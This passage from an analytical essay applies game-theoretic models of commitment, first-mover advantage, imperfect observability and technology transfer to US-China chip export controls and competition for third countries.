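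The leader also has to be unable to back down. If it can back down, the follower may retaliate and wait, knowing that the leader would rather lose 5 than 7. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". A commitment leaves the other side with the last opportunity to avoid the damage. His example is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other driver has to give way.

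If both drivers commit, they crash. Schelling imagines two bargainers who each commit by letter before the other's letter arrives, and are then bound to incompatible positions. Two governments that each rush an irreversible restriction into law could likewise end up with −7 each, although either would have yielded if it had seen the other's move in time.

### Binding oneself to match

In a prisoner's dilemma, a power can gain by committing first to a rule for answering the other's move, but not by committing to a fixed move. Suppose Washington binds itself to stay open if China does and to restrict if China does. When China then moves, it gets 0 by staying open and −3 by restricting, so it stays open and both powers get 0. This requires China to act before Washington does, or at least to promise how it will act.

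Washington needs a binding commitment for only half of the rule. If China restricts, Washington would restrict anyway, because −3 is better than −5. Schelling suggests calling such a statement a warning, and keeps the word "threat" for something that its maker would prefer not to carry out. But if China stays open, Washington has to give up the 2 it could get by restricting, so that half is a promise China has good reason to doubt. In Schelling's version of the prisoner's dilemma, at least one player must be able to commit to not cheating, and then the other can safely go first.

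A government that keeps showing that it is ready to retaliate reinforces the half of the rule that its rival already believes. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the government lacks a way to show that it will not restrict a rival that stays open.

In chicken, a power that wanted to commit to matching its rival would have to commit to both responses. It would have to threaten to answer restriction with restriction, accepting −7 when it could have had −5, and promise to answer restraint with restraint, forgoing 2. It would also be wasting its power to commit, since committing to restrict outright would get it 2 instead of 0.

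A threat can also fail because it lacks an accompanying promise. Schelling gives an example in which one player threatens to punish the other for making the wrong choice, but would hurt the other even more after the right one. The threat has no effect unless the first player also promises not to do that. The threat of American controls could fail for the same reason. If Beijing expects the controls to stay in place or tighten whether or not it restricts mineral exports, they give it no reason to keep exporting.

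### What can bind a government

Schelling thought it remarkable that there is "no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments". Most available methods are ambiguous or work only now and then.

One of his examples is the US executive branch negotiating under a law it cannot change. If Congress clearly won't meet again in time to amend the law, foreign governments know that the executive branch cannot give way. By the same reasoning, a statute barring the sale of a class of chips would commit Washington to restriction more firmly than a BIS rule does, because BIS can amend or stop enforcing its own rules, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

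Committing to openness is harder. A license permits one sale without guaranteeing the next, as Nvidia learned when Washington halted sales of the H20. A law that guaranteed openness would have to take away the government's power to restrict, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 preserves. American institutions therefore seem better suited to committing the country to restriction than to openness, the commitment that the technology table calls for. A law could commit the country partially by ruling out some controls and leaving others to the agency. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can make only this kind of partial commitment in *The Limits of Commitment*.

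Schelling points out that enforcing a treaty requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Between great powers, the only sure punishment is whatever the injured side can impose when it denounces the agreement, so a treaty largely returns them to the repeated game. It can still make breaches easier to recognize. Schelling notes that a promise not to discriminate works only if the parties define it in objective terms. A minimum tonnage of rare earths, for example, is much easier to check than a promise to treat license applications fairly.

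*Stackelberg Games with the Third Party* (Jiang, Wei and Xue, 2024) adds an outside enforcer to the leader-follower game. In its simplest model, a leading firm announces how much it will produce and a smaller firm plans around the announcement. The leader can then raise its profit by 12.5 percent by producing a quarter less than it announced. A follower that foresees this won't believe the announcement, so a third party holds a deposit from the leader and cuts its payoff further the longer it cheats. The paper suggests enforcers such as industry associations, government departments and banks. None of these has the power over the US or Chinese government that it has over firms, and it is hard to think of an institution that does.

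A power may commit itself more firmly by delivering goods than by issuing documents. Washington can't take back a processor that is running in a Shanghai data center, so shipping chips commits it for as long as they remain useful. Renting out the same chips from a data center in Malaysia doesn't commit Washington, because the supplier can end the service. Likewise, a later Chinese ban can't take back gallium that is already in an American warehouse. A delivery commits a power only for as long as the stock lasts, and it also makes the recipient less afraid of being cut off.

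Vulnerability can serve the same purpose. Schelling compares leaving one's population undefended to the old practice of exchanging hostages, because each side then behaves well for fear of what it could lose. An American promise of openness is more believable if American carmakers have no mineral stockpile, though few officials would want to defend that policy to Congress.

If neither power can make a firmly binding commitment, they can still divide the bargain into small steps. In Schelling's illustration, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. Dividing the prisoner's dilemma above into ten equal steps would cut the gain from cheating on one step to 0.2 and the victim's loss to 0.5, and the cheater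 would still risk losing the value of the remaining steps. The latest extension of the 2025 truce, to January 10, 2027, added only about two months. An extension that short is a weak commitment, but it similarly limits what either side can lose.

### Who would choose to lead

The United States has usually moved first. In Löchel and Tang's account, it opened the trade investigation of 2017, the tariff war of 2018 and the chip controls of 2022, and China replied each time. China's first reply, in 2017, was to appeal to trade rules, and it retaliated only after the tariffs. But governments don't always agree on who started, and if each believes it is only replying, each will wait for the other to stop. On Taiwan, Löchel and Tang write that Washington sees Chinese bomber flights as the opening move, while Beijing may see them as a response to American arms sales. A similar dispute is possible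 over technology, because China announced its self-reliance program, Made in China 2025, three years before the tariffs.

Players can also choose when to move, as in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988; published in a journal in 1990). In one version of the model, each player first announces whether it will move early or late. If the announcements differ, the late mover sees the early move before replying, and if they are the same, the two move simultaneously. The table applies this to the games above, with the American payoff first.

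| Game | US leads | China leads | Same time | Preferred timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology table | 5, 10 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | US early, China late |
| Chicken | 2, −5 | −5, 2 | −2.5, −2.5 (mixed equilibrium) | Both early |
| Stag hunt | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 or −3, −3 | Either order |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | No preference |

In the technology table, both powers prefer that Washington lead. China gains even more from this than the United States does, so Beijing would have reason to delay its own measures until Washington commits. In chicken, each power does better by moving early, whatever the other announces, so both move early and neither leads.

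People may be less eager to lead than this suggests. *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* reports an experiment in which subjects acted as firms and announced when they would produce. The theory predicted that both firms would produce in the first period, but a substantial proportion chose the second.

*Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (Amir, 1995) shows that predicting the order of moves requires each player's payoff to always rise, or always fall, with the other's action, as well as each player's best reply to always shift in the same direction. For restrictions, the payoff condition means that being restricted must hurt a power whatever it does itself. That may not hold for China, because an American ban also protects the market for Chinese chips. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports suggest that it values that protection.

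### When the first move is hard to see

A follower can respond only to what it observes, and it can easily misread less visible restrictions, such as slower license approvals. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage.

To see why, suppose that in the technology table Washington moves first and China receives a signal of its move that is right 99 percent of the time. If China is certain that Washington will stay open, it will treat any sign of a restriction as a false alarm and stay open too. But then Washington can restrict without provoking a reply and get 6 instead of 5. China therefore can't be certain that Washington will stay open, and the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is mutual restriction, as in the simultaneous game.

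Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016), Turocy computes the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same pattern of best replies as the technology table. When signals are 99 percent accurate, the example has three equilibria: one with no commitment, one in which the leader rarely makes the committed move, and one in which it nearly always does. The last exists as long as the signal is at least 75 percent accurate.

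The same calculation for the technology table gives an equilibrium of high commitment if the signal is at least two-thirds accurate.

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance that the US stays open | Chance that China stays open after a signal of restriction | Average US payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.4% | 89% | 4.98 |
| 90% | 94.0% | 85% | 4.77 |
| 80% | 87.5% | 76% | 4.29 |
| 67% | 77.8% | 0% | 0 |

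China usually gives Washington the benefit of the doubt, but it retaliates just often enough to remove the gain from cheating. If the two powers settled on this equilibrium, even fairly poor information would preserve most of the value of leading. The payoffs do not guarantee that they would, because mutual restriction remains an equilibrium whenever accuracy is below 100 percent. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reassuring part of this result to games with more players. It shows that, apart from special cases such as exact ties in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives approximately when the noise is small.

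The cost of observing the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's move, payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the move. A follower that is already sure of the leader's move has no reason to pay to observe it, and if the follower doesn't observe it, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds that this value is fully preserved in a mixed equilibrium of a contest where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

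Laboratory evidence favors the critics of Bagwell's result. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a test of four versions of a game much like his, with signals of different quality. The test found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Those players had clear rules and repeated rounds to learn from, but Beijing has to judge what a delayed chip license means from far fewer cases, and the officials who delayed it may not have settled on a policy.

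## Choosing how strict to be when the rival can build its own

In the games so far, a power either restricted or stayed open, and the other power could only restrict in return. American chip policy often falls between restriction and openness. Tech Policy Press reports that under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's H200 had to pass third-party testing in the United States before export, and shipments to China could not exceed half of domestic US sales. China can also respond by making what it can't buy. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025.

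Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect smuggling and rented computing power to be the first responses to a chip ban. They argue that in the longer run a ban strengthens China's economic incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. A leader that anticipates this has to estimate how much each increase in strictness will add to the rival's own industry.

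### The payoffs

The following model is illustrative and doesn't come from a published source. The United States chooses strictness *q*, from 0 (open trade) to 1 (a complete ban). China chooses self-sufficiency investment *m*, measured by the share of the restricted technology that it can replace, also from 0 to 1. Their payoffs are

- for the United States: *Gq*(1 − *m*) − *Wm* − *Kq*²/2
- for China: −*Jq*(1 − *m*) − *Vm*²/2

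The product *q*(1 − *m*) is the share of the technology that China actually has to do without.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | American gain, mostly in security, if China went without the technology entirely | 4 |
| *W* | American loss if China became fully self-sufficient | 2 |
| *K* | How fast the cost of restricting rises with strictness | 4 |
| *J* | Harm to China if it went without the technology entirely | 2 |
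| *V* | How fast the cost of replacing the technology rises | 4 |

Because strictness and investment are squared in the cost terms, each additional step costs more than the last. American companies lose little when the controls bar a few military buyers, but they lose a whole market when the controls bar every Chinese buyer. Likewise, China can replace older chips far more easily than the most advanced ones. The factors of one-half only simplify the marginal costs, which become *Kq* for strictness and *Vm* for investment.

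*W* covers permanently lost customers, competition abroad from Chinese chips, and the lost ability to threaten a cutoff later. Limiting these losses often conflicts with increasing *G*. The American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) wants export policy to delay China's progress and also to keep China dependent on American semiconductors for as long as possible. Stricter controls serve the first aim but undermine the second if China responds by building its own chips.

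### Solving for strictness and investment

China takes *q* as given when it decides how much to invest. A little more investment saves it *Jq* and costs it *Vm*, so it invests until the two are equal:

*m* = *Jq*/*V* = *rq*, where *r* = *J*/*V*.

The number *r* measures how strongly China's investment responds to American strictness. It is high if going without the technology would harm China a lot or if replacing it is cheap.

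If both powers choose at once, Washington takes *m* as given. A little more strictness gains it *G*(1 − *m*) and costs it *Kq*, so it chooses *q* = *G*(1 − *m*)/*K*. Combining this with China's reply gives

*q* = *G*/(*K* + *Gr*).

*W* does not appear in this formula because Washington takes China's investment as given, however much Chinese self-sufficiency would hurt the United States. Likewise, *h* dropped out of the simultaneous yes-or-no game.

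If Washington commits first, it knows that *m* will be *rq*. Its payoff becomes *Gq*(1 − *rq*) − *Wrq* − *Kq*²/2, which is highest at

*q* = (*G* − *Wr*)/(*K* + 2*Gr*),

or at zero if *Wr* is at least as large as *G*.

With the values in the table, *r* = 0.5 and the results are as follows.

| Who moves first | Strictness *q* | Investment *m* | US payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.22 | −1.11 |
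| United States | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.56 | −0.68 |
| China | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Open trade with no Chinese investment would give both powers 0.

When the United States moves first, it is much less strict than in the simultaneous game, and both powers do better. It gives up 0.56 of its gain from denial, but saves 0.61 in lost sales and other costs of restricting and loses 0.29 less to Chinese self-sufficiency. China gains because it faces a milder restriction and spends less on getting around it.

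The leader's formula gives a lower strictness than the simultaneous one whenever China responds at all. This reverses the usual Stackelberg result for competing firms. *Stackelberg Independence* (Hinnosaar, 2019) explains that a leading firm typically produces more than its followers because its large output discourages them. A stricter export control instead encourages the follower to invest, so the leader chooses a less strict one.

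If *W* rises from 2 to 8, an American leader initially gains 4 per unit of strictness, but each unit also causes half a unit of Chinese investment, which lowers the American payoff by 8 × 0.5 = 4. With any further strictness, the loss exceeds the gain, so the leader does not restrict at all. In the simultaneous game, strictness stays at 0.667 and the American payoff falls to −1.78. Washington would prefer open trade to its own policy, but would have no reason to change that policy unilaterally.

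If China leads, it knows that Washington will reply with *q* = 1 − *m* in this example. China's payoff is then −2(1 − *m*)² − 2*m*², which is highest at *m* = 0.5. China invests more than it would against a fixed restriction, because each chip it can replace also makes restricting less worthwhile for Washington. American strictness drops to 0.5, but China gains only 0.11 compared with the simultaneous game, because much of the benefit of the milder restriction goes into paying for the extra factories. China does better, at −0.68, if Washington leads, so both powers prefer the same order of moves, as they did in Löchel and Tang's technology table.

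That outcome requires the United States to commit to a level of strictness. Once China has settled on investing 0.1875, Washington would gain by tightening to about 0.81, and its record gives reason to doubt that it would keep its commitment. Besides the H20 reversals, ITIF notes that Washington required licenses for chip design software in May 2025 and dropped the requirement in July.

### How strongly China responds

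The same calculation for other values of *V* shows how much depends on the cost of replacing the technology.

| *V* | *r* | *q*, simultaneous | *q*, US leads | US payoff, simultaneous | US payoff, US leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.11 | 0 |

Being able to commit matters most when the rival can catch up cheaply. If replacement were impossible, *r* would be zero and Washington would choose a complete ban in either game.

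More painful restrictions also raise *r*. Doubling the harm *J* to 4 has the same effect on an American leader as halving *V*, and lowers its strictness from 0.375 to 0.17. *J* is China's loss, so unless the American gain *G* rises with it, a larger *J* mainly gives China more reason to invest. Even if *G* doubled too, the leader would choose a strictness of only 0.3.

Too much strictness can be worse than none. With the original values, and allowing for China's reply, the American payoff is 3*q* − 4*q*². It peaks at *q* = 0.375, falls to zero at *q* = 0.75 and reaches −1 under a complete ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game by Yoon and colleagues with a similar result, in which excessively strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation. In their model, loose controls also do harm by letting evasion persist, an effect missing from the game here. They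 favor calibrated enforcement that keeps compliance affordable for companies.

#### Would China do it anyway?

A common defense of strict controls, and one with some merit, is that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without them. The Cipher Brief cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support for semiconductors from 2014 through 2030. That support began eight years before the controls of October 2022. The model so far is wrong on this point because China invests nothing in it under open trade.

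The defense can mean two different things. Suppose China would replace a quarter of the technology even under open trade, but still responds to strictness as before, so that *m* = 0.25 + *rq*. An American leader then lowers its strictness from 0.375 to 0.25, because there is less left to deny. Now suppose instead that China replaces a quarter of the technology whatever Washington does. The leader raises its strictness to 0.75, since being strict no longer provokes anything. So the argument supports strict controls only if Chinese investment is unresponsive, and large spending before 2022 doesn't establish that. (Nor does the jump in equipment spending in 2025 establish the opposite, because other things changed too.)

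#### Delay

Factories take years to build. Suppose the period that matters is ten years and Chinese substitutes arrive after five. China's investment benefits it for half as long, so it invests half as much at any given strictness, and the substitutes weaken the restriction for only half the period. If the United States moves first, the combined effect is the same as cutting *r* to a quarter of its value, and the best strictness for the United States doubles to 0.75.

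This is probably the best argument for strict controls within the model. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive should want stricter controls than someone who expects a long rivalry, even if they agree on every other number. The calculation assumes that Chinese self-sufficiency stops hurting the United States after ten years. If lost customers still matter after that, the leader should loosen the controls somewhat.

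#### Investment that can't be undone

China can stop building factories, but it has little reason to tear down the ones it has. Suppose Washington sees no Chinese substitutes and starts with a complete ban, and the two powers then take turns responding to each other's latest move. China replaces half the technology, and Washington cuts its strictness to 0.5. If China could shrink its industry, it would then reduce *m* to 0.25. Washington would tighten again, and the two would settle near the simultaneous outcome after several rounds of loosening and tightening.

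If the factories stay, the sequence stops at *q* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.5, the same values as when China leads, and the United States again gets −0.5. Loosening a control after the rival has built its own supply limits American losses from lost trade, but it doesn't make the rival dependent again. Beijing limited H200 imports after Washington had relaxed its own policy, which fits this pattern.

#### A threshold for investment

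The reply *m* = *rq* is a straight line because the model uses squared costs, and results that depend on such a choice can be fragile. In the textbook Stackelberg model, for example, a leader's output doesn't depend on how many firms will follow it. Hinnosaar finds that this property fails if demand is not linear, costs are not constant or the firms differ.

Suppose China faces a fixed cost of 0.125 to start a chip industry. Investing saves it *q*²/2 before that cost, where *q* is strictness, so it invests only if strictness is above 0.5. As leader, the US can now set strictness at 0.5, avoid triggering Chinese investment, and get a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0.56. This is stricter than its choice without the fixed cost, but less strict than in the simultaneous game. Allowing sales of weakened chips like the H20 could be seen as an attempt at such a policy. In practice nobody knows where the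 threshold is, and China has probably crossed it for many products since 2022.

### The Silicon Sword

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (Woods, 2024) applies Stackelberg models to American chip controls. The United States moves first, and the strictness of its controls is a continuous variable, *S*, instead of a choice between "lenient" and "strict". Cost functions represent the burdens of each policy.

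The article also includes a version of the semiconductor game played over repeated rounds and uses Bayesian priors, which are starting beliefs that a player updates as evidence comes in. For a robustness check, Woods draws on algorithms for security games in which the leader is unsure what type of follower it faces. This is sensible because Washington doesn't know China's *V*. He also cites research on how hard it is to coordinate technology policy within China, a problem that would make replacement more expensive.

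Woods concludes that the United States can use its current advantages in semiconductors to force China into difficult trade-offs. He describes this as a shift from containing China's rise to an offensive policy of imposing steep costs.

China also faces a hard choice in the strictness model. At a strictness of 0.667, it loses 1.33 if it does nothing and 1.11 if it invests optimally. But any restriction that matters to China would leave it with a hard choice, so these losses don't show that the restriction is good for the United States. China's losses are the same whether *W* is 2 or 8, while in the simultaneous game the American payoff is 0.22 in one case and −1.78 in the other. Evidence that controls have put China in a difficult position therefore doesn't rule out that they were a mistake.

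Washington might value hurting China for its own sake. If it valued each unit of Chinese loss as highly as a unit of its own gain, it would raise its strictness as leader from 0.375 to about 0.56. That is still below the 0.667 it would choose in the simultaneous game if it placed no value on Chinese losses.

An earlier article by Woods, *When the chips are down* (2023), simulates the rivalry with a form of machine learning in which each player learns by trial and error which moves earn the highest rewards. It doesn't assume that either government can foresee the other's reply. It emphasizes the risk of breaking up the global technology system and weakening the institutions that govern it. The two articles address somewhat different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But the first-mover advantage in the later one requires a leader that can predict the response to its policy, and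 a government that learns only by trial and error may never gain it.

### Sharing technology with a possible enemy

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a different reason for withholding technology, which is the danger that the follower will turn better technology into weapons.

The game has two stages. First, a technology leader decides whether to share a dual-use technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Then both countries simultaneously divide their resources between consumer goods ("butter") and arms ("guns"). If peace holds, each country keeps the goods it made. If conflict breaks out, each country gets a share of all the goods equal to its share of the guns. The probability of peace is the model's measure of security.

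When the leader shares its technology, the laggard can produce more goods, which enlarges the pool that the leader may win a share of. But a larger pool is more worth fighting over, and the laggard also has more resources for arms, so both countries arm more heavily.

When conflict is certain and the two countries have equal resources, a laggard with less than a third of the leader's technology produces only guns. Any small improvement in its technology means more guns, which makes the leader worse off. Above one third, the laggard produces goods as well, and further improvements benefit both countries.

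A transfer usually raises the laggard's technology level by a large amount at once, so the leader has to compare its payoff before and after. The table applies the equations of Camacho and colleagues to a leader whose technology level is 8, assuming that conflict is certain and that the laggard can absorb everything the leader transfers.

| Laggard's technology | Leader's payoff if it refuses | Leader's payoff if it shares |
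|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the second row, without a transfer, the laggard makes 1 gun and no butter, while the leader makes 2 guns and 6 butter. The leader gets two-thirds of the butter, or 4. After a transfer, both countries have a technology level of 8, and each makes 4 guns and 4 butter. The leader gets half of the 8 butter, or 4. The transfer therefore doubles the laggard's payoff from 2 to 4 and leaves the leader's unchanged.

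In this example, the leader refuses to share its technology if the laggard starts with less than one-eighth of the leader's level. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap". The leader won't share because poverty limits how heavily the laggard can arm, and this refusal keeps the laggard poor.

The trap is larger if the laggard struggles to use what it receives. If the laggard can reach only half of the leader's level, the leader refuses to share whenever the laggard has less than about 26 percent of the leader's technology. If it can reach a third or less, the leader never shares. Better security shrinks the trap. When peace is as likely as conflict, the leader refuses a laggard that can reach its full level only if the laggard has less than about 5 percent of the leader's technology. A very poor laggard might not welcome the added security, though, because it makes no goods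 of its own and lives on what it can seize.

#### Does the trap describe China?

China is not clearly far behind the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research by Cheung that found Chinese AI models competitive within months of leading American releases. If "technology" meant only AI models, the United States would share them in the basic version of the arming model. But the arming model's definition of technology also includes things like education and infrastructure, which are harder to compare.

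The prediction also depends on how the model treats consumer production. In an extension, Camacho and colleagues assume diminishing returns to effort in producing consumer goods. If returns diminish fast enough, the laggard puts so much of any improvement into arms that the leader's payoff falls, however small the gap between them. This version can explain American controls on a near-equal rival, but it relies on an assumption about consumer production that has no obvious connection to chips.

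A second extension lets the countries differ in size. If the laggard has more than three times the leader's resources and can absorb the technology fully, the leader always shares it. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a simple reading, with population as the measure of resources, implies that the United States should share its technology. The leader shares in this case because, as the smaller economy, it would put all its resources into arms and live off its share of the larger country's output. Few US policymakers would describe that as their plan, which is a good reason not to apply the model too literally to these two countries.

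Camacho and colleagues test their main predictions on patents that inventors in one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Sanctions alone had no clear effect on these flows. Between leaders and laggards with sanctions in place, flows were lower when the gap in patenting was wider, and they were higher when the laggard had more patents, as the theory predicts. The second result became statistically insignificant under a stricter definition of leaders and laggards. More importantly for the US-China case, China counts as a leader because it is among their top ten inventing countries, so the results come mostly from other pairs of countries. Patents are also a weak measure of shared technology, since filing one abroad protects an invention from being copied there.

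### What each model assumes about catching up

Much of the difference between these models comes from what the follower can do without the leader's help.

| Model | How the follower catches up | Consequence for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness model | By paying to replace what it can't buy, more so under stricter controls | Hold back, or don't restrict at all |
| Woods | With difficulty, given America's current lead | Controls force hard trade-offs on the follower |
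| Camacho and colleagues | Only by receiving the leader's technology | Refusing keeps a far-behind laggard weak |

The laggard in the arming model has no research program, so a refusal can never provoke one. Suppose instead that it could acquire the technology on its own with some probability. In the first row of the arming table, refusing gains the leader 0.9 if the laggard stays behind and nothing if it catches up. The leader would still refuse, because refusing never leaves it worse off. Now add lost sales worth 0.5 whenever the leader refuses. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the laggard's chance of catching up is below about 43 percent. If refusing itself makes catching up more likely, as in the strictness model, the leader should compare that threshold with the laggard's chance of catching up after a refusal.

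The strictness model, in turn, leaves out arms, so the single number *G* has to cover whatever China does with the technology. The arming model suggests that *G* may vary with how far behind China is, and may even be negative if a more prosperous China would be a better partner than a poor and heavily armed one.

How easily China can catch up also differs by technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes one assessment that China is "generations behind" in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest chip features, while Cheung finds Chinese-made chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. *V* is therefore high for lithography machines and lower for chips. If the model's other values stay the same, the United States, as leader, would restrict the machines more strictly than the chips.

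Controls on machines also make it more expensive for China to produce its own chips. If they raised *V* for chips from 4 to 8, an American leader would increase its strictness on chips from 0.375 to 0.58, and its payoff would rise from 0.56 to 1.02. Allowing machine exports while keeping a strict chip ban would be a mistake, because it would give China both a reason to replace American chips and the means to do so.

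## Adding the countries that buy from both powers

The effects of a chip ban on China depend on countries outside the rivalry. The ban fails if data centers in Malaysia rent out the same chips to Chinese companies. If it works, those companies also have less to offer buyers in Brazil or Indonesia. A two-player table can include these effects in *h* and *d*, but those values change whenever another country switches suppliers, and the table doesn't model that country's reasons for switching.

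Washington has had some success in getting help with its restrictions. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes using language models to search earnings calls and analyst reports for signs of government pressure. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell China less of specific technologies.

The two powers also compete for customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that the US AI Action Plan supports exporting the full range of AI technology to allies. China promotes its own technology abroad, and in July 2026 the chair's statement at the World AI Conference recorded an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

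### The Great Game

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. Each power makes an input, such as chips, and a finished technology, such as AI services. Each power's AI industry uses inputs from both powers, and its costs fall as it produces more. "Boundary" countries buy finished technology from both powers, while allies can use technology from only one.

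The game has three stages:

1. Both powers simultaneously set an export wedge, which is a tax or subsidy on the inputs they sell to each other.
2. Both powers simultaneously make demands of third countries and threaten to cut off any that refuse. A power can demand that a country change suppliers, or that it hand over money or make political concessions. Each country accepts or refuses each power's offer.
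3. Production and trade follow.

The third countries are the followers, and neither power leads the other. The leader-follower structure comes from the order of the stages, because when the powers set their export wedges, they anticipate the demands that both will make later and how third countries will respond.

### When containment pays

A third country accepts a demand as long as complying leaves it no worse off than being cut off would. Each power's leverage over the country is therefore the difference between what the country earns with both technologies and what it earns with only the rival's, and the power can demand concessions worth up to that full amount.

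To see how a chip restriction changes that hold, suppose that a third country earns

10*x* + *by* − *x*²/2 − *y*²/2 − *Kxy*

from *x* units of American AI and *y* units of Chinese AI. (The form follows *The Great Game*, but the numerical examples in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.) The number *b* is what the first unit of Chinese AI is worth after paying for it. *K* measures how easily one product replaces the other, and is 0 if they have separate uses. If the country buys the best amounts, the American hold over it is (10 − *Kb*)²/[2(1 − *K*²)]. An American chip restriction then makes Chinese AI more expensive, and *b* falls from 10 to 8.

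| *K* | American hold before | American hold after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.4 |

If the restriction costs the United States 5 in lost chip sales, it is worthwhile when *K* is 0.5 but not when *K* is 0.2. When the American and Chinese products have separate uses, making the Chinese product worse gives Washington no extra leverage. The American product also has to be attractive. If its first unit were worth 6 instead of 10, the gain at *K* = 0.5 would be only 2.

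Clayton and colleagues find the same two conditions in their full model, which includes economies of scale and the rival's response. A power contains its rival when the two offer close substitutes and its own technology is valuable to third countries. When the products are largely separable, or the power has little influence over those countries to gain, it accommodates its rival and focuses on profit.

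A country may tax chip exports for profit, not only to contain a rival. In the paper's numerical examples, the best export tax is positive even when the products are nearly separable, because a seller with market power gains by charging more. The effects on influence count against the tax in that case and favor it only when the products are closer substitutes. The 25 percent share of H200 sales that President Trump announced could therefore reflect either profit or containment. Profit alone can't explain a complete ban, which earns nothing from the sales it blocks.

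A power's demands on third countries are a better sign of whether it is accommodating or containing its rival. An accommodating power may even want them to buy more of its rival's AI, since Chinese AI companies that sell more abroad also need more American chips. A containing power asks them to buy less, which raises the rival's costs and makes its product less attractive to others. Clayton and colleagues give the example of Huawei's 5G equipment. US pressure on European countries to reject it made it less attractive even to countries that Washington couldn't pressure directly.

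Third countries also influence how one power responds to the other's export wedge. If the products are substitutes and economies of scale are small, each power responds to a higher wedge by raising its own when allies are more sensitive to prices than boundary countries are, and by lowering it when allies are less sensitive. These responses resemble "match" and "do the opposite" in the two-move game. A modeler who assumes a fixed reply pattern for China is therefore also making an assumption about demand in other countries.

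Evidence is incomplete on how close the substitutes are. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, at roughly similar rates. American patents almost never mention these models, though companies may have legal reasons not to name them. This points toward containment in AI models, but buyers outside the two countries may see the choice differently.

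Open models also weaken the central threat in *The Great Game*. Beijing can't take back a model that a country has already downloaded, so it has little leverage over the model's users. But a country that Washington threatens can still fall back on open models.

### What third countries gain and lose

Once both powers have taken what they can, a boundary country keeps what it could earn without the United States, plus what it could earn without China, minus what it earns with both. In the example, that is 50 + 50 − 100 = 0 when the products have separate uses, and 50 + 50 − 66.7 = 33.3 when *K* is 0.5. The country keeps more in the second case because it could switch suppliers, even if it never does.

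The American chip restriction is aimed at China, but it also lowers the third country's payoff from 33.3 to 26. Washington gains the 7.3 that the country loses, while China's hold over the country falls from 16.7 to 6.

Rivalry can also help third countries. If Washington tells a country to buy less from China and Beijing tells it to buy less from America, the two demands partly cancel out. Each power may also make its own technology more attractive, which improves the country's alternative to the other power. When the powers accommodate each other, their demands reinforce each other and the country can end up worse off. Allies do worst in this model, keeping nothing because they have no second supplier.

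Clayton and colleagues sketch an extension in which the two powers bargain with each other and act like a single power toward all other countries. If they also combined their threats, the country in the example would keep nothing instead of 33.3. A chip deal that both the US and China welcomed could therefore harm the countries that buy from both.

### Why a dominant power might hold back

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model third countries that can prepare for coercion by setting their own industrial and trade policies before a single dominant power makes its demands.

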